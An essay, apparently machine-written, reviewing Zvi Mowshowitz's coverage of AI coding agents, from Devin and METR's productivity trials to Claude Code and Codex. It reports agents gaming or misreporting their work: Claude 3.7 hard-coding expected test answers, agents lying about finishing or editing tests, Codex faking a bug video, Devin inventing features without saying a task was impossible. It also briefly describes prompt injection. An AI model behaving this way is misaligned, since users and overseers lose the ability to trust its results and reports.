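# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI coding agents, from Devin to Claude Code

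## Devin in March 2024: his first judgement of a coding agent

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter about developments in AI. It regularly covers coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a software task, write and run the code, read the results and try again, with little or no human input between steps. His coverage begins in March 2024, when the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent named Devin, and continues through Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that he began using at the end of 2025.

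Mowshowitz came to the subject from outside software engineering. In *Bet on it*, a podcast interview with Patrick McKenzie, he described about ten years of playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering, followed by sports betting, a personalised medicine start-up that failed, the trading firm Jane Street, and a year or so of trading crypto. In 2020 he began posting weekly updates on Covid. When the pandemic wound down, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace them, and his readers held him to it. He now calls himself a "rogue journalist about AI" and says he has worried since about 2007 that AI could threaten human existence. Justin Gary, a former Magic teammate who hosts the podcast Think Like A Game Designer, says Mowshowitz publishes five posts a week.

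Most of those posts consist of other people's words. Mowshowitz pastes in tweets or a passage from an article and adds a sentence or two, so it is easy to credit him with a line he was only quoting. He also tells readers how far to trust the people he quotes. In *On Devin* (2024), he introduced the developer McKay Wrigley as "very much a maximum acceleration guy" and told readers to calibrate for that. In *Claude Codes* (January 2026), he warned that Wrigley is "often super excited". Judging a claim by who makes it is a bettor's habit, and he explained to McKenzie that a sportsbook learns a good deal from which customers place which bets.

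A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, a program that gives the model tools, files and instructions and feeds the result of each step back to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents as agents that "can both write and execute code". Executing code sets them apart from chatbots, whose users have to test the code themselves. An agent can run a function it has written, read the error message and try again.

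### What Cognition announced

Scott Wu (2024) presented Devin on 12 March in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the demonstrations it built a website that simulates the Game of Life and put it online, fixed a bug in the logarithm calculations of an algebra library, and set up the fine-tuning of a language model from only a link to the research code. It also took a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that involved running a computer vision model and compiling a report on the output. Only a select few customers had access then, according to Slashdot's *Cognition Emerges From Stealth To Launch AI Software Engineer 'Devin'* (2024).

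The announcement gave one measured result, a score on SWE-bench. Each task in this benchmark starts from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone filed with one of twelve open-source Python projects. The AI gets the issue and the project's code and has to change the code. It solves the task if the project's tests then pass.

Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the test, and it resolved 13.86% of the issues, or about one in seven. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told the model exactly which files to edit. Slashdot attributes the higher figure to Anthropic's Claude 2. Devin wasn't told which files to edit, so the fair comparison is with 1.96%, a sevenfold gain.

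A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz cross-posts, pointed out that some of the tests require a method name that the issue never mentions, which probably makes a perfect score impossible. A passing test also shows only that the code works, not that anyone would want to maintain it.

### Why he believed the demos

Mowshowitz published *On Devin* six days after the launch, and he started from the assumption that all demos are "supremely cherry-picked". The entrepreneur Austen Allred had just proposed a new rule that everyone should presume an AI model fake if its makers show it only in tightly controlled demos. Mowshowitz agreed with the rule, except that he didn't consider it new.

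He made an exception for Devin because of what three people had published about it. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had written that the demos were not cherry-picked and that Devin was "in my experience, very impressive in practice". Mowshowitz called him a credible source. Wrigley had published a half-hour session with Devin that did not look selected, though Mowshowitz allowed for people's tendency to publish the sessions that go well. Ashlee Vance had written an article in Bloomberg and, according to Slashdot, had used Devin himself. Mowshowitz concluded that Devin was a "quantum leap over known past efforts" at carrying out long tasks, adapting along the way and fixing its own mistakes.

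Collison's testimony is the weakest of the three, and Mowshowitz relied on it first. Wu thanks Collison by name among the company's supporters, and a reader replied under *On Devin* that Collison was an investor in Cognition. Mowshowitz carefully discounted Wrigley's enthusiasm but did not mention Collison's tie to the company, though that tie doesn't make Collison's report false. Three people with early access can establish that Devin was able to do impressive things but not how often it did them, and none of the testimony Mowshowitz cites includes a count of failures.

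The only success rate Mowshowitz had was Devin's SWE-bench score, and he misreported it. He wrote that Devin could do "actual real jobs on Upwork" 13.8% of the time, with nothing but a prompt to figure it out. Cognition never gave a success rate for Upwork. The most likely source of the error is the launch tweet, in which Cognition (2024) mentioned the Upwork jobs and the benchmark score a sentence or two apart. A tweet that Mowshowitz quotes just below his own sentence correctly gives the figure as a SWE-bench score. A commenter on LessWrong corrected him, but the error had already spread. In *Breakthrough in AI agents?*, Siebe (2024) had shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum with an AI-generated summary that included the Upwork percentage.

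The difference matters because an Upwork client may have only a rough idea of what they want, and somebody has to work that out before writing any code. A SWE-bench issue comes with a description, a codebase and a set of tests to check the solution. Reading 13.8% as a share of paid jobs makes Devin look much closer to being able to do paid work than anyone had shown. To his credit, Mowshowitz drew little from the figure. Later in the post, still attributing it to Upwork, he argued that doing "presumably the easiest" 13.8% of projects did not put anyone close to automating software engineering, which he agreed was at least three to five years away.

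### Jobs, and the question of why Cognition was selling

Mowshowitz expected Devin to help programmers' employment at first and harm it later. He thought it would make their skill more valuable as long as people who can code get more out of it than people who can't. Wrigley likewise advised a worried reader to learn to code. Mowshowitz thought this benefit would end when either so many people were coding that all the software worth writing got written, or the AI no longer needed a coder. He thought this was "a ways off", and added that once it came, people in other lines of work should not feel safe either.

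A Twitter user called Anton had asked why Cognition, if it really had a working AI engineer, would sell it as a product instead of running a thousand copies and building everything. Mowshowitz partly agreed in *On Devin*, using a comparison from his betting days. Winning picks offered for sale can only be so good, because a seller with a large enough edge would make more by betting, and he applied the same reasoning to someone selling a software engineer.

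But he thought the limit was still quite high. Customers will use the tool for small jobs that would never be worth sending to Cognition. Expanding a company is hard, and having more engineers does not provide the managers, architects or ideas it also needs. Selling the product also generates user data that helps improve it.

I think the reply works against Anton's inference, and only against that.

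 A company with a mediocre agent would be selling it too, so the fact of the sale tells a buyer very little either way.

### His practical objections

Mowshowitz's first worry was about what he called subtle failures, which happen when people use the product as intended. In *On Devin*, he wrote that an AI is reluctant to warn a manager that a proposed project is a mistake. A senior engineer will tell a manager that something can't be done and explain why, even when it is technically possible. Mowshowitz expected an agent to go ahead and do it. He also expected agents to create "a long term time bomb mess" by writing code with little thought for who would maintain it, how it had to fit the rest of the system, or what comments later readers would need.

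He didn't think better incentives would easily fix this, though he hoped people would learn to put such considerations into their instructions. Going from isolated tasks to large, maintainable projects seemed to him "AGI complete", or about as hard as building an AI with general human ability. The post also quotes a Twitter user, GFodor, on managers relieved to replace senior engineers who object with AI ones that comply but do shoddy work.

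His second worry was the risk to himself. He could easily see how useful such a tool would be day to day and was "roaring to go", "Except, how would I dare?" In *On Devin*, he gave the example of having Devin download some code from GitHub, say for a new image model, and make a few tweaks. That means giving an AI a command line and letting it run whatever it downloads from the internet. He asked how he could protect his bank account, online accounts, reputation and hard drive. His solution was a second computer that runs only Devin and holds no passwords he cares about. He presumed that many people would skip such precautions unless the makers built them in. He treated these risks as separate from his larger fear of AI that improves itself, which he did not have about Devin as it was then.

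Cognition had built in part of this protection by running Devin in its own sandbox, so the user's hard drive was never much exposed. A sandbox can't protect the user's accounts in the same way, because an agent needs the credentials to do anything useful with them. Mowshowitz later accepted some of that risk. In *Claude Codes*, he is letting an agent handle his files and, increasingly, his email, while "not zero scared".

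### A month of trials

The best test of this came from Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) at the AI lab Answer.AI. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, they report that they gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results.

| Kind of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
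| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin succeeded at three tasks. It moved data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker had it build a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn, working entirely from his phone. It also wrote research notes for a Discord bot, with code that was not quite correct but useful as a sketch.

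The trial showed both of the quality problems Mowshowitz had complained about. The team asked Devin to put several applications on a single deployment at Railway, a hosting service that does not support this. Devin spent more than a day trying, invented features that did not exist, and never reported that the task was impossible. When it built an integration between two applications, the result was "spaghetti code" that was harder to understand than the integration would have been to write from scratch. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. Mowshowitz had also asked how a user could know when to rely on the results, and the trial supported this concern. Devin produced a colour theme that looked fine until someone tried to modify it and found that it did nothing and the colours on the screen were the defaults.

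His enthusiasm about Devin's usefulness was less justified. Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so they had to check everything. Whitaker concluded that Devin could manage only jobs so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

Three successes in twenty tasks, all from one team, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Several tasks were also hard because they used Answer.AI's own tools, which Devin handled badly even when given the documentation. But Answer.AI published its results ten months after the launch, so Cognition had had time to improve the product. The five failures at modifying existing projects are the hardest to reconcile with the launch claims, because SWE-bench samples that kind of work. These results don't describe current agents. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer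 Martin Fowler's website, dates the big jump in agents' ability to November 2025, with a new Anthropic model running in the Claude Code harness.

Some readers had been more sceptical from the start. James Sullivan, a software engineer, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that Devin was "very overhyped". He described it as existing abilities in a new interface, labelled an "AI software engineer" to attract funding. He estimated that only 20% of software development is writing code, and that perhaps 5% is the simple sort that Devin did in the demos. He gave no source for those figures, but the Answer.AI results are much closer to his expectations than to those of the launch-week enthusiasts.

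They do not settle his claim about repackaging. A commenter on LessWrong similarly guessed that Devin was calls to OpenAI's existing models plus a lot of messy prompts and scaffolding. The commenter took this as a sign that large jumps in coding ability were near, since if a better harness could get that much more out of existing models, better models in the same harness would go further. Cognition did not explain how Devin worked, which Mowshowitz praised as both safe and smart, so nobody outside the company could say how much of the sevenfold gain came from the harness and how much from the model.

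## Cursor, vibe coding and the 2025 trial that found developers slower

Cursor is a popular code editor that lets programmers work alongside an AI, rather than hand it a task and wait for the result, as they did with Devin. It is a modified copy of Microsoft's VSCode with a chat window and an agent that can search and edit files, run commands and debug its own work. Mowshowitz started building a Chrome extension in it.

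In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted about a way of using Cursor that he called "vibe coding". In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he says he dictates his requests aloud, accepts every change without reading it and pastes error messages back in without comment. If the AI can't fix a bug, he works around it or asks for random changes until it goes away. The code grows beyond what he understands. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

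Mowshowitz soon used "vibe coding" more loosely. Later that month he gave the heading "Vibe Coding Reports" to a collection of launch-week reactions to a new model. Some came from people working on large software projects, who presumably read their code.

### Claude Code and Codex at launch

The new model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February with the first preview of Claude Code (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). A user starts Claude Code from the command line in any folder, and Claude can then read and edit the files there and run commands. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Mowshowitz told readers who code to "definitely use Claude first". He said little about Claude Code except that it "looks good". He had joined the waitlist but was too busy to lobby for an early place, and he wasn't sure he should be comfortable with the level of access it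 needed. He had raised the same worry about Devin, but it applied more directly to Claude Code, which worked on the user's own files.

Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 against prompt injection, which hides instructions for the AI in material it reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's defences stopped 88% of attacks when Claude was operating a computer. Mowshowitz called the other 12% "awful" and presumed that anyone using Claude this way outside a sandbox would have to restrict it to approved sites. Anthropic also reported that after repeated failures Claude 3.7 sometimes wrote code that simply returned the answers a test expected. This resembles the subtle failure Mowshowitz had predicted in 2024, because the user sees a passing test.

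His praise for the model's coding rested mostly on other people's reports. He had not had much chance to try it and described himself as "a terrible coder". The only programming advice he endorsed from experience came from Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, who keeps notes on Claude's repeated mistakes and brings them into each new conversation. He had been doing everything in one long conversation because the mistakes came back whenever he started a new one. The reactions he printed were mostly enthusiastic, and he said he had left out a few that amounted to "meh". Several came from people who had produced something striking, such as a cloth simulation, from a prompt or two, but had not timed their ordinary work with and without the model.

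OpenAI launched its Codex agent on 16 May, according to Willison's blog. Codex ran in the cloud, typically for one to thirty minutes, and could do many tasks in parallel. Each task had its own sandbox, with no internet access while the agent worked. Four days later, in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, Mowshowitz judged the underlying model and the ability to run tasks in parallel excellent, but the product "much less practically useful than rival agents". It was slow and needed a lot of hand-holding. He thought it suited advanced users with a lot of work to delegate, and he expected OpenAI to fix the shortcomings fairly easily.

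Mowshowitz again relied on reports from other users. He warned that OpenAI was picking out and amplifying the favourable ones, and he preferred the replies to his own Twitter threads. This reduced the effect of OpenAI's selection but didn't make the people replying more reliable. A commenter said that one of the most excited people he had quoted was probably a hype man and should be disregarded.

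His accounts of his own use were discouraging. Much of his frustration with AI coding came from wanting software that interacts with "persnickety websites", which Codex could not reach. He had access to Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, but did not bother with it because it needed so much supervision that he might as well do the job himself. Whitaker had reached the same conclusion about Devin.

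Codex was then available only on a $200-a-month plan. In *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, Mowshowitz called that "chump change" for a programmer if the tool raised productivity by even a few percent over its rivals, and told readers to ask whether it did. The arithmetic is sound, but programmers deciding whether to subscribe have to estimate the gain, and most would go by how much faster the work feels.

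### How METR ran the trial

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had been testing that kind of judgement since February. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for a mean of five years.

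Each developer listed real issues to work on, splitting any likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they wanted, or none. When it was forbidden, they couldn't even use autocomplete based on a language model. METR gave the developers a Cursor subscription and some live training, and when allowed AI they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, submitted the code for their projects' usual review, and recorded the time they spent, including any revisions after review.

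The trial defined its tasks before the random draw, which was an improvement on earlier work. Some studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. Others had used artificial exercises. In one that Becker and colleagues discuss, programmers using AI finished 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server, which resembles much of the material in language models' training data.

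METR's measure is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. A negative number is therefore a saving. Here is what the results mean for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 36.6 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37.2 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 45.6 |
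| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48.0 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71.4 |

After the study, the developers believed AI had saved them 12 minutes on such a task, but it had added more than 11.

The trial can still cast doubt on self-reports even though the developers also reported the measured times, because recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken some other way. METR estimated that difference by comparing the two sets of tasks, and it had screen recordings to check whether the developers followed the rules.

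The confidence interval around the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, or from about 61 to 83 minutes on the hour-long task. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, considers the error bars "made up". He also objects to calling the study a randomised controlled trial, since it had no separate control group and all 16 people worked under both conditions. Comparing tasks done by the same person is reasonable, because it removes differences in skill between programmers. Still, 246 tasks from 16 people provide less evidence about programmers in general than 246 tasks from 246 people would. The low end of the interval is also close to no effect. The finding that developers misjudged their speed is more secure, because the 20% saving they believed they had made lies far outside the interval.

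### Why they might have been slower

Mowshowitz responded on 18 July with *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. He called the trial "proper" and praised METR for publishing a result that surprised its own researchers. He then looked for reasons AI had done so badly in this setting.

His main explanation for the slowdown was the kind of projects involved. A maintainer with years of experience knows many things about a codebase that the AI doesn't, and these projects had high standards for the code they accepted. The developers kept only 39% of the code that Cursor generated, and much of that needed reworking. METR's data support his explanation, since the slowdown was smaller on tasks that the developers knew less well. The trial also provides little evidence about vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, because its participants had to read the code, and other maintainers usually read it again.

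One reader replied that the projects were probably in the models' training data, so they could hardly be the worst case for AI. A senior engineer commenting on Mowshowitz's site disagreed, saying that in their experience AI was most useful on work they already knew how to do and worst with unfamiliar languages and libraries. METR's figures suggest the opposite on average, though some programmers may well be like that engineer.

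Mowshowitz also suspected that hourly pay contributed to the slowdown, because it left a "large temptation to let the AI cook". One participant had described looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. Developers were paid hourly with or without AI, so pay can explain the slowdown only if AI created more opportunities to get distracted. It did create some, since METR found that with AI allowed, developers spent less time coding and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle.

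Mowshowitz added that better models had come out since the trial, and that the developers had divided up their work before knowing whether they could use AI. He thought users do better by choosing tasks that suit the tool. He also reported the views of Quentin Anthony, who had the best result of the participants, taking 38% less time with AI. Anthony blamed the slowdown on poor habits, such as repeatedly asking the AI for a complete fix in the hope that one would work. Mowshowitz accepted all of Anthony's points but did not think they were enough to explain the slowdown.

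None of these explanations fully accounts for why the developers kept using the AI when it slowed them down and they were free to work without it. David Rein, one of the METR researchers, offered two possible reasons. They may have thought it was speeding them up, in which case the misjudgement helped cause the slowdown, or they may have found working with it so much more pleasant that they didn't mind the extra time.

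### Emmett Shear's objection

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, called METR's analysis "wildly misleading". He pointed out that only one of the 16 developers had used Cursor for more than a week, and that this developer was 20% faster with AI. In his view, METR had measured people learning an unfamiliar tool and found out almost nothing about experienced users.

Rein answered that the developers were not new to AI. Seven had spent more than a hundred hours with language models, another seven between ten and a hundred, and two less than ten. Seven of the 16 had used Cursor before, and it was the main editor for about three of them. Rein and Shear disagreed mainly about whether using Cursor is a separate skill. Shear thought hours spent asking ChatGPT for help would carry over very little to Cursor, while METR expected them to carry over well.

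The experience of Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome team, partly supports Shear. Google's rules kept him from using most of the leading AI coding tools at work, so before the trial he had tried AI-assisted programming only on weekend side projects.

Mowshowitz sided with Shear on the question of skill, but he said it still needed explaining why METR saw no improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. If people improve quickly with the tool, they should have been getting better in that time. The developers spent about 20 hours of the trial with AI allowed, and they were still no faster with AI when each person's first eight AI tasks were left out. Mowshowitz said he could see the question "going either way".

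One reader suggested that getting better with a coding agent partly means preparing the project for it, by writing down the project's conventions and building tools the model can use. Developers who are recording their time on each issue have little reason to do that. This is plausible, and it would mean Shear could be right about experienced users even though no learning was visible during the trial. Another reader, who had advised METR on its statistics, was less sympathetic to Shear. By the end, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor, and METR staff who had seen the recordings thought them reasonably competent. The experts who forecast large time savings had also been told that only a quarter of the developers knew Cursor, which was an underestimate.

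If Shear is right, a new user may need more than 50 hours with Cursor before it saves any time, and may believe throughout that it is already helping. Inexperience could explain why the developers were slower, but their estimates of their own speed were still wrong.

### What he changed his mind about

Mowshowitz was "somewhat convinced" by Shear and wanted someone to repeat the trial with people who had worked full time with the tools for at least a few weeks. He called the result "a meaningful update" because it was so far from what people expected and the participants did not seem to be learning. But he said it had not changed his estimates of the "normal case" much, and he still thought AI was "a vast productivity enhancer for most coders". He now considered Claude Code the core of the best set of tools, with Cursor second.

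He also wrote that people's own reports of productivity gains from AI "cannot be trusted". This problem had made METR more pessimistic about using staff surveys to track how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. Some readers also moved their forecasts for advanced AI to later dates.

His two conclusions are hard to hold with equal confidence. He could fairly say that 16 maintainers working on code they knew intimately don't represent most coders, and METR had said much the same. But he cited no measurement for the vast gain he expected elsewhere, and the launch-week testimony that filled his earlier posts was the kind of evidence he had just agreed not to trust. Earlier experiments, with the drawbacks already described, measured gains on simpler tasks and would have supported a more modest claim.

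Several readers thought that he and the people he quoted had been too lenient on AI. One accused the study's critics of "hitting the copium" and found it absurd that anyone would need more than 50 hours with a tool before it helped. Another complained that people were dismissing the study based on the kind of gut feeling it had discredited. This commenter expected much of the value of automated coding to come from experienced developers, so a poor result with them mattered even if the setting was hard. A third asked whether Mowshowitz would now filter self-reported speed-ups more strictly, a fair question because so much of his coverage depended on them.

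### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers again submitted tasks, more than 800 in all, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. This time the raw results suggested that AI sped developers up. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

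METR doesn't consider these figures a reliable measure of how much AI was helping developers. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which kept time savings of 90% out of the average. Some participants also failed to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

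METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were probably getting more from AI than in early 2025, but called its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The argument for a lower bound depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, developers overestimated the overall benefit, but their forecasts were somewhat accurate about which tasks would go better with AI.

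The second experiment could have been the replication Mowshowitz asked for, with people who knew the tools well. But it had the most trouble keeping those people, and METR thinks it is probably missing the heaviest users of AI. Much of its data may also predate December, the month before which coding agents "basically didn't work" and since which they "basically work", as Karpathy wrote two days after the update in a post that Willison quotes.

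## Claude Code and Codex in 2026: what he built and what he gained

Mowshowitz's own experience fits Karpathy's dating. Around the turn of the year he was using Claude Code with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. On 9 January 2026 he published *Claude Codes*, the first in a series of posts about coding agents. He ended the series on 8 May with *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*. He wrote that everybody knew by then that the agents were good, and that he would go back to covering them in his weekly posts. Unlike most of his earlier coverage, the series includes results from his own projects.

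### A browser extension that started working

The Chrome extension he had begun in Cursor automates routine work in publishing his newsletter, which is made up largely of quotations. It builds a table of contents with working links, removes empty sections and copies a finished post to WordPress and Twitter. One keystroke captures a tweet, and another pastes it in as a formatted quotation with a link to the original.

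He got some of the extension's core functions working in Cursor, with earlier models, by reading a lot of code and fixing it by hand, but then he got stuck. He got stuck again in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, "suddenly everything started working, usually on the first or second try". In *Claude Code #4* (February 2026), he added that the extension is in a language he does not know, and that writing it himself would have taken "orders of magnitude more time".

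Mowshowitz changed the model and the harness at the same time, so his experience can't show which made the difference. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had asked why anyone would choose Claude Code over Cursor when both offer the same model. Someone guessed in reply that Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* (March 2026) that OpenAI has confirmed it trains Codex models in the Codex harness.

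### A betting system that didn't

His other project was to rebuild Aikido, his old sports handicapping system, which worked out its own odds so that he could bet when the bookmaker's were wrong. Claude Code quickly produced something that "kind of worked", and it was very good at finding and downloading data, which used to take him a lot of time. Then enough things went wrong that he gave up on vibe coding it. He blamed himself for not guiding the agent closely enough in a field that was so adversarial and so sensitive to mistakes.

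Errors are easier to notice in the extension than in a betting model. When the extension fails, he sees a broken link or a quotation that looks wrong, but a betting model with a bug still produces odds. Bettors put their money where their odds differ most from the bookmaker's, so they tend to bet on the numbers the bug has distorted. Aikido also depended on many fiddly, counter-intuitive choices that an agent can't fill in from general knowledge, because choices everyone knew would give him no advantage.

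His new plan was to find the complete program and its data on an old computer and have Claude work from them. A working original gives an agent something to check its work against. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (February 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Christopher Ehrlich, who had Codex translate the 1989 game SimCity into another programming language without reading the code himself. Ehrlich fed both versions the same arbitrary inputs and had the agent keep working until the results always matched. He warned that the model would otherwise lie about having finished, or change the tests to make them pass.

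Having a working program to rewrite doesn't guarantee success. Mowshowitz mentioned in March that he had tried having Claude Code rewrite an old C# project in Python, but the result was too slow to use and he had to switch back. He did not say whether the project was Aikido.

A LessWrong commenter had similarly mixed results. While building an app with precise requirements, they found that Claude Code could be trusted only with very small pieces and left a mess. Soon afterwards, on a whim, they used it to build a code editor in under six hours. The editor basically worked, though the commenter had read none of its 4,300 lines. They wondered whether practice explained the difference. The looser requirements probably helped too.

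### Ten minutes a day

In January Mowshowitz estimated that the extension was saving him about 10 minutes a day. That comes to about 61 hours a year, or 43 counting only weekdays. In the same post he quotes much larger claims, including one from a developer who felt he was outproducing companies with more than a thousand programmers.

He also wrote that Claude Code was still "net negative for my observed output", because he was spending so much time organising files and laying groundwork. He expected that to change. Both statements can be true, since the 10-minute saving doesn't account for the time he spent building the extension. He didn't say how long that took. If it took 30 hours, he would have to use the extension daily for six months to save that much time.

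METR's trial showed that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down. Mowshowitz's 10-minute figure is easier to trust because he had formatted posts by hand for years and knew how long it took, whereas METR's developers had to imagine doing a particular task another way. His "orders of magnitude" claim is more like their guesses, but he is very likely right that he saved time on the coding, since he would otherwise have had to learn a new language. He also says the extension is the only reason he can post his articles to Twitter at all, a benefit the 10 minutes doesn't include.

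By February he was doing 100% of his coding through agents, but he still wrote his posts almost entirely by hand, apart from the quotations. The coding figure doesn't show how much he gained. How he writes matters more, because posts are what he produces, and the agents mostly helped with the work around them. In March he said that his prompts almost never kept an agent busy for more than 10 minutes, and that he wasn't trying to code hard things.

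He knew that improving a set-up can take the place of useful work. Later in January he told readers to keep getting real use out of their tools while improving them, or they would end up improving how they improve them. In *Claude Code #4*, he wrote that new tools lower your productivity while you build and learn them, but that with good planning you should "turn the corner reasonably quickly". He also quoted the writer Jasmine Sun, who was less sure. She said that playing with Claude Code had probably delayed her post by a week and had taught her how many of her problems were "not software-shaped".

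Mowshowitz replied that people need a coder's mindset to notice which problems a program could solve, for example when they are about to do something for the third time. By late March he had lowered the threshold to once, if there was any chance of doing something similar again. That may be too low, since he had Claude Code make a tool for getting clean transcripts of videos and, as of March, had used it only on the example that prompted it.

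### Checking code you couldn't have written

In *Claude Code #4*, Mowshowitz argued that writing code and verifying it are different skills, that either can be harder, and that knowing how to tell an AI to debug code is a third skill. He was disagreeing with Rishika Gupta, a Twitter user who had claimed that people who can't write a piece of code can't find the bugs in it. He can usually debug his extension because he understands its logic, even where Claude worked out that logic.

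Mowshowitz knows what the extension is supposed to do, which helps. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent six years building poker programs for his doctorate, took on a project where the right answer is harder to recognise. Over the holidays he had Codex write a solver for the river, the last betting round in poker, and made a second version with Claude Code. As a sanity check, he asked Claude Code for the expected value of always folding when the player already has $100 in the pot. That player loses $100 every time. Claude gave a loss of $93 and said this was close to $100, so it was probably fine.

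It was a bug in how the program accounted for blockers, the cards in one player's hand that the opponent therefore can't hold. Claude acknowledged the bug only when Brown told it to consider blockers. Codex made different mistakes. Brown didn't think many other people could have built the solver this way.

Brown could have written the code himself, but he exposed the bug with a question about poker, which someone who knew the game and couldn't program might also have asked. His story therefore may not support Gupta. He did much worse with the graphical interface, where he had little experience. After a dozen attempts neither agent had built what he wanted. He couldn't tell whether he was asking for something impossible, and he wished the agents had told him. Mowshowitz had predicted that failure in his 2024 post about Devin.

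An agent can also fabricate the evidence. The programmer Dan Luu describes a case from 2025 in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* (2026). He asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It named one and made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. So a person can verify code they couldn't write, but only if they know what a correct result looks like and can check for it without relying on the agent.

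The agent sometimes catches the human's mistake. In January Mowshowitz recommended setting the number of days that Claude Code keeps old sessions to zero, to save them forever. A reader pasted the advice into Claude Code, which warned that zero would delete everything immediately and set the number to 99,999 instead.

Karpathy still advised programmers to watch the agents "like a hawk" on any code they care about. Mowshowitz said he had a head start on people who were giving up on reading and understanding all their code, since he had never tried to do either. In April he suggested treating code as a black box if it passes its tests, few people will use it and it can't do much harm. His extension meets that standard, but Aikido doesn't, because any error could cost money.

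### The 100X engineer, and everyone else's job

Karpathy asked how agents would change the gap between an average programmer and a "10X engineer", who gets ten times as much done. Mowshowitz predicted in February that agents would let poor coders, "including yours truly", do things reasonably well. But he expected the best engineers to pull further ahead as they learned to supervise swarms of agents, leading to "more of the 100X engineer".

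His extension is evidence for the first half, as are the winners of a Claude Code hackathon he reported in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*: a personal injury attorney, a cardiologist, an electronic musician, a roads worker and one software engineer. He had less evidence for the second half. He wasn't running swarms himself, because he hadn't worked out how they would benefit him, and he cited no measurement of the gap.

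Some later testimony tends to support Mowshowitz. Willison (2026) said on *Lenny's Podcast* in November that his engineering skills let him operate agents so fast. He has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is good for other people to use as well as for themselves. This is consistent with the idea of the 100X engineer and with Mowshowitz's extension, which he designed around his own work.

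Mowshowitz kept his 2024 view that AI would help employment before harming it. When a Twitter user asked why Anthropic was advertising more than 100 developer jobs if Claude Code now wrote all of its own code, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, answered that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next. Mowshowitz commented that this "still leaves plenty more jobs. For now." Later in March he discussed a prediction that AI will eventually be better than people at supervising AI. He expected "eventually" to come much sooner than most people think, at least for work that can be specified well. In 2024 he had called the point where AI no longer needs a coder "a ways off".

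### Claude Code or Codex?

In January Mowshowitz called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "for now, special", and noted that the excitement had almost entirely skipped Codex. That changed on 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which it called "the most capable agentic coding model to date" (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the same day.

Mowshowitz judged the two combinations competitive for writing code and considered Opus 4.6 clearly better for most other purposes. The benchmarks were also split. Codex led by 77.3% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, and Opus led by 72.7% to 64.7% on OSWorld, which tests operating a computer through its screen.

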